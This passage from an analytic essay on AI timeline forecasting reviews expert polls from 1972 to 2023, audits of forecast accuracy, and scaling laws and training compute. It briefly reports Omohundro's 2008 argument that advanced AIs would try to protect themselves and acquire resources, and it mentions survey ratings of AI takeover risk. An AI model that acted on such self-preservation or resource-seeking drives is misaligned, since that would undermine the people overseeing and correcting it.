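| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, but this is imprecise because anyone who expected a wait of 35 years had to round up or down. The published figures also vary slightly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the five results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. Those add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.

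The respondents also rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most expected AI to enhance human culture rather than let it atrophy.

In June 1972, Michie and nine other researchers met at Lake Como in Italy, and he reported their concern that city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that nobody fully understood or controlled. According to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, the participants put off doing anything about the risks until machines were more capable. They said it was too early to speculate about how their work would affect society.

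Michie did not say who chose the 67 people or how many others declined to answer. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he may not have run the poll himself. He offered the poll only as a sample of subjective opinion, because he thought nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting progress in AI.

Even so, the poll is good evidence against the belief that early AI researchers all expected success within twenty years, since nearly three-quarters of the respondents expected it to take longer. AI Impacts compared the poll with a collection of published forecasts, only eleven of which were from before 1980, and noted that people tend to be more optimistic in public statements.

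The poll is weaker evidence about the 1950s and early 1960s, because by 1972 researchers had had sixteen years since the Dartmouth conference to find out how hard the problem was. Muehlhauser thinks the hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, and he quotes Moravec's claim that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But some people were cautious even then. In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider suggested that people and computers might work as partners for 15 years before machines could do much of the thinking alone, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

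The respondents who expected human-level AI by 1992 were wrong by any definition. If the AI of 2026 counts as human-level, the median was about four years too early, which is very good for a forecast made 54 years ahead. If it doesn't count, the median was too early by an amount that is still unknown. The largest group, which answered "more than 50 years", was right, but that answer has no upper limit and would also have been right if human-level AI had arrived in 2500.

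### Nine products with dates

At about the same time, Oscar Firschein and three colleagues in California tried to predict when specific products would appear. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973) explains their aims. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's answers and may then revise their own. Their account in IEEE Spectrum (1974) describes a panel of 41 AI experts and gives the dates by which the panel expected prototypes of nine products.

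| Product | Expected prototype | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identification by voice, fingerprint or face | late 1970s | right for fingerprints, decades too early for faces |
| Medical diagnosis using data directly from patients | about 1980 | partly right: programs diagnosed a few kinds of disease from data that doctors typed in |
| Factory robot that can see and handle parts | about 1980 | about right for simple, carefully arranged tasks |
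| Machine that takes spoken orders from a large catalog | about 1980 | at least ten years late |
| Game player that people can teach new games | 1980 | at least 25 years late |
| Tutor nearly as good as a human teacher | early 1980s | about 40 years late |
| System that monitors information and draws its own conclusions | early 1980s | about 40 years late |
| Typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a typist | mid-1980s | more than 30 years late |
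| Computer-controlled artificial organs | mid-1980s | partly right: surgeons implanted an artificial heart in 1982, but the liver still has no permanent replacement |

Four of the nine forecasts were at least partly right. The other five products were ten to forty years late, and most of them depended on ordinary language. The team recognized this difficulty. In their example, a car runs over a toy in a driveway, and someone says that "it" needs repaving. A listener has to know that people repave driveways, not toys or cars. A separate workshop of engineers was also too optimistic, predicting that all nine products would probably be available within 15 years, along with several others, including a machine that used an animal's brain and visual system.

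The panel's dates are hard to reconcile with Michie's poll, in which at most one or two people expected human-level AI within ten years. Firschein's experts expected a prototype tutor in about that time, although a tutor that good would need much of the knowledge and language ability of an educated adult. The two groups were different people, and a prototype is easier to build than a finished product, but this probably doesn't explain a forty-year error. A specific product can seem closer than human-level AI simply because it is easier to picture. Firschein and his colleagues wrote that they were aware of a tendency to overestimate what was possible soon and underestimate what was possible later, but the forecasts were still wrong.

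### The polls of 2005 to 2012

The next expert poll about human-level AI that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005, when the sociologist William Bainbridge questioned contributors to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. In 2006, the audience at AI@50, a Dartmouth conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, voted with wireless devices. Bruce Klein, an enthusiast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), ran an informal survey in 2007, and Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned people at the AGI-09 conference in 2009.

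*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll of attendees at a conference in Oxford. Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Müller and Bostrom polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. AI Impacts collected most of the results.

| Poll | Respondents | What they were dating | 10% chance | 50% chance, or median date | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
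| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | machines functionally equivalent to the brain | – | 2085 | – |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | simulating every aspect of human intelligence | – | after 2056 | – |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | – | 2030–2050 | – |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | 35 | human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
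| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 | matching people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | doing most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These dates cannot simply be averaged, because the pollsters asked different groups about different kinds of machines, and some people took part in more than one poll.

### Definitions, recruitment and wording

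Kruel got one of the earliest dates partly because his definition was narrow. It required no physical skills, and the machine could be better than people at some of the four subjects and worse at others. The AI of 2026 arguably meets this definition already, nine years before the median forecast. Müller and Bostrom's definition required a machine to do most human professions, many of which are manual. They later admitted that "most professions" was unclear, because it could mean most kinds of job or the jobs that most people have.

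In the AGI-09 poll, the same 21 people estimated dates for three different achievements, which tested the effect of definitions more directly. Their median dates were 2030 for passing an exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Language models could pass children's exams by the early 2020s, so even a group committed to building general AI was too cautious about the easiest achievement.

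Who was surveyed also mattered. Bainbridge's respondents, few of whom worked in AI, gave the latest date. Müller and Bostrom asked all four of their groups the same question, which makes comparisons between those groups fairer.

| Group | Answered | 50% chance of human-level AI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
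| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why people who build general AI gave earlier dates. Someone who expects success soon is more likely to choose the work, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But these researchers may also know more about the problem than specialists in areas such as image recognition. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance were only ten years apart. The difference probably did not come from general optimism about AI, because the AGI group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average, compared with 8% for the most-cited authors.

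People who considered the subject foolish may not have answered. Dreyfus refused, telling Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check for this kind of bias in who responded, they pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. Those three did not give consistently later dates, but three answers can't rule out a bias. Sandberg and Bostrom also described the Oxford poll as a small study of a self-selected group that proved nothing in particular.

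Müller and Bostrom also left answers of "never" out of their medians. This made little difference to the 50% date, for which only seven people answered "never", but 28 of the 170 did so for the 90% date. If those 28 answers were counted as later than any named year, the median would move from the 71st to about the 85th of the 142 years named, ordered from earliest to latest, and would probably be later than 2075.

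Wording alone could change the answers a lot. At AI@50, 41% of voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The organizers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, and only 14% said never. The questions differ a little, since "every aspect" might include emotions, but that difference seems too small to explain such a large gap.

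The clearest evidence comes from a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). One group forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. Another group forecast the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. One possible explanation is that the second group had just considered particular jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder.

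Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. According to Levermore (2023), when the 2016 respondents were asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, their median answer was 40 years away, but when asked how likely it was to arrive within 40 years, their median answer was 30%. Many of them probably made up an answer on the spot.

Besides asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48%, ahead of neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). The last three became the main ingredients of AI in the 2020s. The approaches people chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave, so the dates seem to reflect a general impression of the field rather than a view about how AI would work.

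### Researcher surveys from 2016 to 2023

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, which avoided the worst recruitment problems of the earlier polls. Of those contacted, 352 people, or 21%, responded. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation |
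|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed, while the date for it being able to do every occupation moved 26 years further away, although AI had improved greatly. The date for every task then moved thirteen years closer in a single year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

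In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If knowledge of AI had determined the answers, seniority and citations should have mattered more than where the researchers had studied.

The surveys also asked about 32 specific milestones, which are easier to score. Levermore checked the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Moving every forecast 1.5 times further away would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and moving every forecast 1.5 times closer would have worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the dates among the milestones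 at random worsened it to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which milestones would come first.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander found in *Through a Glass Darkly* that by mid-2023, nine milestones had arrived earlier than they expected and none later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, a program had been good enough to win the World Series of Poker since 2019, but they didn't expect one until 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

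Alexander suspects that researchers habitually predict five to ten years for any task that seems moderately hard, whatever the date of the survey, because that sounds like a reasonable wait. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about halfway between not moving and moving the full six years. The habit caused little error in 2016, when some tasks were about six years away, but by 2022 those tasks were months away or already done.

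The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016, researchers predicted that AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, in 2051 and prove theorems good enough for a top journal in 2066. AI could do both by 2026, about 25 and 40 years earlier than predicted. Respondents in 2022 had already moved these dates to 2027 and 2037. Progress on games and physical tasks was slower than expected. The 2016 researchers thought AI would beat the best players of the video games *StarCraft* and *Angry Birds* by 2020 and fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Alexander judged that it had done none of these by mid-2023.

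Forecasting skill did not obviously help. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with excellent records on other kinds of questions. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, almost the same date as the researchers, and only a 1% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030.

### Crowds and famous forecasters

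In 1972, pooled opinion was a better guide than individual forecasts. The median forecast of 2022 in Michie's survey was much closer than the dates Simon, Minsky and Good had published, which ranged from the late 1970s to 2000. The median was also safer than the answer of one respondent chosen at random, who had about a one in four chance of saying 1992 or earlier.

The polls of 2005 to 2012 compare less favorably. If the AI of 2026 counts as human-level, their medians were all at least four years too late, and most were at least fourteen years too late, so Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028 were closer. Probabilities allow a fairer comparison. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, which linear interpolation puts at about 19% by 2026. Legg's 2011 forecast gave 10% by 2018 and 50% by 2028, or 42% by 2026 using the same method.

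| Forecast | Chance by 2026 | Brier score if human-level AI has arrived | Brier score if it has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 19% | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Legg, 2011 | 42% | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Legg did better than the crowd on a lenient reading but worse on a strict one. But Legg is easier to choose now than in 2012, when a reader looking for a well-informed individual could also have chosen Hanson, whose poll implied a wait of centuries, or Deutsch, who would not give a date. The crowd's median was never the best forecast available, but it was never as bad as Simon's, and a reader could use it without guessing which expert to trust.

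Pooling forecasts cancels individual errors, but not an error that everyone makes. In 1972 the respondents disagreed widely, and the median fell between those who expected success within twenty years and those who expected it to take more than fifty. In 2022 most machine learning researchers underestimated language models, and asking 740 of them instead of 67 did not correct the error.

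## The first audits, 2012 to 2022: which methods did better

Learning which kinds of forecast to trust requires scoring many forecasts by the same rules. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the first serious attempt at this for AI in 2012. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, had collected 257 predictions from literature published since 1950. Many, such as philosophers' claims that AI is impossible, had no date. Armstrong and Sotala studied the 95 that included a date for the arrival of human-level AI.

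### The database of 2012

Armstrong reduced each forecast to one year. For a range, he used the midpoint, and when a forecaster gave probabilities, he used the year given a 50% chance. He counted a poll as a single forecast by its median respondent, so a poll of 67 computer scientists had no more weight than one journalist. He also had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date, which changes the forecast by fifteen years.

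Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2014 that the resulting dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, even without those beyond 2100. Most of the forecasters therefore had to be wrong by a decade or more, whenever AI arrived.

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, had proposed in 2007 that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the expected death. If the forecasts had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about 18% would have fallen within those five years on either side, so the data give Kelly's theory almost no support.

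The other theory, that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, did better. A forecaster who names such a date sounds relevant but will probably have retired before anyone can prove it wrong. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 followed a similar pattern, and Armstrong and Sotala thought newer forecasts might well suffer from the same biases.

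The similarity to the failures is weaker evidence than it looks. A third of 15 forecasts is only five, and a forecast could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed, which excluded most forecasts of a long wait. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1965 was wrong by decades, but the same forecast made in 2005 gives 2025, which looks good if the AI of 2026 counts as human-level.

### A misread column

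The best-known result of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts' research on timelines, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), she showed that the result came from a mistake in reading the spreadsheet.

To identify experts, Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had reached the date. Its possible entries included "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" meant that an expert had given a date without reasons, or that a layperson had relied on experts. Exactly 62 forecasts had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. The 33 supposed non-experts included AI researchers who had explained their forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala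 agreed that they had made the error.

Some of the groupings were absurd. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two other people appeared in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Marcus Hutter, a prominent AI theorist, counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who wrote the disputed article about Shakey, counted as an expert. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but that this was enough to make the comparison nearly worthless.

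Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by who had made them:

| Forecasters | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages in the last row could come from only eight forecasts. The correction removed the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but the table doesn't show that any group knew more than another. Researchers working on general AI gave earlier dates, as they did in the polls, and this will help their score only if human-level AI arrives early.

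The misread column did support a different result, that people who gave reasons and people who didn't chose similar dates. Grace found this unsurprising, since Kurzweil's date hardly depends on whether he mentions computer hardware. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, reported that when he persuaded people in conversation to change one part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely changed, and he suspected that this might be true of his own. If this pattern is common, many published derivations may have been justifications for dates that people had already chosen. Moravec is a partial exception, because he published his numbers and revised his dates when the numbers changed.

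### When expert judgment works

Armstrong and Sotala's second reason for distrusting experts did not depend on the spreadsheet. It came from the psychologist James Shanteau, who reviewed studies of experts in 1992 and concluded that how well they perform depends mainly on the task. The table applies some of his conditions for good performance to AI timelines.

| Experts tend to do well if | They tend to do badly if | Forecasting human-level AI |
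|---|---|---|
| they get feedback | they get none | none for decades |
| the task repeats | the task is unique | unique |
| they agree about what they are judging | they disagree | they disagree, even about what "human-level" means |
| objective analysis is available | they have only subjective impressions | mostly subjective |
| they can divide the problem into parts | they can't | possible, but few people did it |
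| people expect some errors | people expect almost none | people expect errors |

Only the last condition clearly favors the forecaster. Feedback is probably the most important condition. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, and can learn from hundreds of such results a year. Someone who forecast in 1972 that human-level AI would arrive in 2022 had to wait fifty years for a single result, too late for the lesson to be of much use.

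Forecasters can improve these conditions somewhat by dividing the problem into parts and making short-range forecasts along the way. The surveys of machine learning researchers fit this explanation. In 2016, the researchers' answers about specific milestones showed some skill, but their answers about full automation depended heavily on how the question was worded. Forecasters can also ask an expert which factors matter and turn the answer into a simple formula. In several fields, such formulas have predicted better than the experts who supplied the factors.

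The research supports wider uncertainty for everyone. It doesn't make an amateur's guess any better, because amateurs get no more feedback than experts do and know less about the subject.

### Lessons from five famous cases

In a 2014 study, Armstrong and colleagues examined five predictions: the Dartmouth plan, Dreyfus's criticism, Kurzweil's 1999 book and two philosophical arguments. They mainly wanted to show how to get a testable claim out of a text that doesn't obviously contain one.

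The most difficult case was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions that let him answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. He concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either, however well it performs. His argument sets no limit on what machines can do, but Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions behind it. They were that philosophical progress on the nature of understanding might help people design AI, that programs manipulating labeled symbols would not succeed, and that a project using brain-like components would have an advantage over one that copied the mind's functions.

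They judged the first two predictions correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic programs, and the third too early to call. The move is good evidence for the second prediction but poor evidence for the first, because philosophers had little to do with it. The third is still unclear in 2026. Neural networks are loosely modeled on the brain, but they run on ordinary digital chips, which Searle's distinction would have excluded.

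The other argument came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that advanced AIs of almost any design would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought he had given strong evidence that an AI *could* develop such drives, since these would help it achieve nearly any goal. But they thought the claim that most AIs *would* develop them needed further assumptions, because many people turn down power and don't try to improve themselves.

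From the five cases, they concluded that all the forecasters were overconfident and that predictions based on models were better than those based on intuition. They also recommended imagining that somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett, had made the prediction, to check whether the author's reputation was taking the place of an argument.

The evidence that forecasters were overconfident is stronger than the evidence that models improve forecasts. Dreyfus did well for decades without a formal model. The preference for models rests largely on Kurzweil, whose computing trends held up better than his assessment of his own record. Five famous cases are too few to settle the question, but much larger collections of forecasts exist for other technologies.

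### Thousands of forecasts about technology

The largest collection began as a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, first checked 310 technology forecasts. In a larger round, finished in 2012, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 of them.

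In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine forecast attributes and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numbers were more accurate than those based on opinion. According to New Space Economy, experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical trends were better for predicting when.

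The grantmaker Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and checked 435 of them. It counted a forecast as successful if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

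| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The effect of the method in this ranking is hard to separate from the effect of the source document. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from one RAND Corporation report of 1964. Half of the numerical forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural population, and most of the rest came from a NASA report on space. Success rates among the documents that used numerical trends ranged from 20% to 68%, a wider gap than the gap between the best and worst methods. The size of cities a decade ahead is also much easier to predict than the date of an invention, whatever the method.

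Mullins also concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. Her results don't support this for expert opinion, which succeeded 17% of the time after she removed outliers. The other four methods in the table did beat 21%. Her test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and rejected that assumption only if the method's results were bad enough. A method with a small sample can easily pass such a test, and one minor method passed with a single success in eight.

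Experts also did no better on *whether* something would happen. Of their 58 forecasts in the trimmed sample, 19 (33%) had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 (67%) for numerical trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, so these figures don't refute the earlier result, but they make it doubtful as a general rule.

A third finding, that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early, could badly mislead a reader interested in AI. Mullins could measure an error in years only if the event had happened, so she left out every prediction that had not yet come true. Her calculation would exclude Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

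### Time horizon and field

The audits disagree about whether distant forecasts are less accurate. The differences depend partly on how the auditors defined success.

| Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, checked by Fye and colleagues | within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Many subjects, checked by Mullins | within 30% of the predicted wait | 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20, 36% beyond that |
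| Military technology for 2020, made in the 1990s | available anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

The military forecasts come from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which also reports the figures for Fye and colleagues in the first row. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements from five sources, including a thriller by a former intelligence officer, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate them from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.76.

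This is an impressive result, but the rules were generous. A technology counted if someone in any country had demonstrated a working system, put it on sale or used it experimentally, even if it had arrived twenty years early. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and did not count important technologies that the forecasters had missed. Their list also contains near-opposites, such as forecasts that aircraft would and would not carry laser weapons, which almost guarantees one success per pair.

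The 30% rule is also more lenient toward distant forecasts, because the permitted error grows with the length of the forecast. A ten-year forecast gets a six-year window, while a thirty-year forecast gets eighteen years. An equal success rate at both distances therefore doesn't mean that people date distant events as accurately as near ones.

Applied to AI, the rule gives Simon's 1960 forecast a window of 1974 to 1986 and Good's 1965 forecast a window of about 1990 to 2010. Both forecasts fail. The median answer in the 1972 poll gets a window of 2007 to 2037, and Moravec's 1988 forecast gets 2016 to 2040. These two succeed on a lenient reading of the AI of 2026, but on a strict reading they are still undecided, because both windows stay open for at least another ten years.

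The audits' findings are more consistent on which subjects were forecast well. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. They also describe a 2002 study in which Richard Albright assessed 1967 forecasts about the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Open Philanthropy identifies these as the 100 technology forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a founding work of futurology by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and considers Albright's method reasonable.

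Albright's explanation was that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper, a trend already visible in 1967. This explanation fits the AI record only in part. Forecasts of computing power did well for the same reason. But Firschein's panel was also forecasting information technology when it predicted in the 1970s that computers would take dictation and teach nearly as well as people within about a decade. Those forecasts missed by thirty or forty years because no measured trend connected cheaper computers to an understanding of ordinary language.

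The audits therefore give more reason to trust projections of computing power than an expert's unaided guess about it, but they don't support the assumption that software will soon follow. Muehlhauser similarly accepted that numerical trends usually beat expert judgment, but he gave hardware extrapolation very little weight, partly because estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude.

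### What long-range audits can't measure

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study, even though Open Philanthropy funded it. Part of the problem is that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1972, for example, a forecaster predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The 30% rule allowed an error of up to 8.4 years, so the forecast counted as correct even though its figure for 2000 was too high.

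Other forecasts were too vague to judge. One, made in 1964, was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, which might count as fulfilling the forecast, but it might matter more that no computer could hold an ordinary conversation. Dropping such forecasts makes an audit easier, but leaves a sample of unusually careful forecasters.

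Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is usually also no baseline to compare their forecasts with, such as a simple method like continuing the existing trend. Without one, a high score may only reflect easy predictions, such as that the world's population will grow.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of political and economic forecasts. He gave experts a fixed set of possible answers, so he knew how often a random guess would be right. He later wrote that their accuracy declined toward chance five years out, and people often cite this as a limit on all forecasting. Open Philanthropy found a smaller decline than that description suggests. Tetlock's 2005 book included only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones, because the rest had not yet come due.

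His later tournaments covered much shorter periods, mostly one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance, while superforecasters did substantially better. This is good evidence that some people forecast better than others, but weak evidence about how well anyone can forecast dates decades away.

### Ninety-five forecasts of one event

The AI record has a more basic problem that better scoring can't solve, which is that all 95 forecasts in the 2012 database concern roughly the same event. If human-level AI arrives late, everyone who expected it early will be wrong together, and whichever method happened to give the right decade will look good whether or not it was sound. By 2012, every forecast whose date had passed had failed, so success rates were all zero and couldn't show which methods were better.

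The forecasters also influenced one another. Muehlhauser found that three groups supplied about 70% of the individual forecasts: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He thought the hardware extrapolations of Moravec and Kurzweil had probably shaped many of the expert opinions that seemed to confirm them.

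A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is only as informative as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With 95 forecasts and a correlation of 0.1, the answer is about nine. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about three. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but 0.3 doesn't seem high for people who read the same books and used the same estimates of the brain.

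Comparing methods takes many independent forecasts. Suppose one method succeeds 48% of the time and another 16%, as numerical trends and expert opinion did in Mullins's sample. An auditor would need about 32 independent forecasts from each method to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference. The well-known pre-2012 forecasts of human-level AI based on compute trends came from about half a dozen people, and at least two of them used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

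Repeated entries make the sample look larger than it is. Kurzweil gave much the same date in several places, and counting each one separately gives extra weight to a forecaster who likes publicity. Neither removing the repeats nor searching the literature thoroughly recovers the forecasts that skeptical researchers never published. Later writers also mostly quoted people who were already famous.

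Muehlhauser responded to all this in 2016 with a very wide 70% interval for human-level AI, 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. But he confidently predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years, and he suggested a test for judging the forecast. The machine would have to do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median paid worker, with no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. No machine met that test within the ten years, if only because many of the occupations are manual.

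## From computing power to intelligence, 2012 to 2026

Projections of computing power did fairly well in the audits, but the audits could not test the assumption that intelligent software would follow. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, became the dominant approach in AI research after 2012 and has since provided a test of that assumption.

### How computation became ability

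A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, which set the strength of its connections. To train a language model, a computer uses it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, measures the error, and changes every parameter slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. The designers can build a program that writes or translates without knowing how to do either themselves, but they have to pay for an enormous amount of arithmetic.

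Researchers had proposed many of the successful designs decades earlier, as Epoch AI points out, but the designs became competitive only when people could run them on much faster machines. Moravec had expected this in 1976, and it counts against McCarthy's view that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's error falls in a very regular way as the model, its training data and the computation grow. These regularities are called scaling laws. Measurements that DeepMind published in 2022 imply roughly this one:

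error = E + k / C^0.15

Here *C* is the training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model, and *k* is a constant. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. Since 100^0.15 is about 2, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part of the error.

The formula assumes that designers divide the computation sensibly between a larger model and more data. The 2020 results suggested that a model ten times as large needed about six times as much data, while DeepMind's results suggested it needed ten times as much. Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a 2022 post by Ajeya Cotra, therefore worried that companies would run out of text. The supply of data did become a concern, but it did not stop progress.

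Scaling laws are good evidence that more computing power reliably improves a neural network. They don't give a date for human-level AI, because they predict a model's error rather than its abilities. Nobody could work out from the formula how small the error had to be before a model could prove a new theorem. Moravec had linked computing power to ability by estimating the computing power of the brain.

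### The bill for training

Training a neural network takes far more computing than running it, the only cost that Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated. A typical language model performs about two operations per parameter to produce a token and about six per parameter to learn from one. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

- Producing one token: 2 × 175 billion = 350 billion operations
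- Training: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

GPT-3 needed 3.5 trillion operations per second to generate ten tokens a second, well below the 100 trillion that Moravec estimated for a human brain in 1998. But a computer running at 100 trillion operations per second would have taken a hundred years to train it. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken the same computer about 160,000 years.

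Moravec foresaw computers 1,000 times as powerful for training robots, but even those would have taken 160 years to train Grok 4. Kurzweil allowed six years for software without estimating how much computing its development would use.

### A billionfold increase

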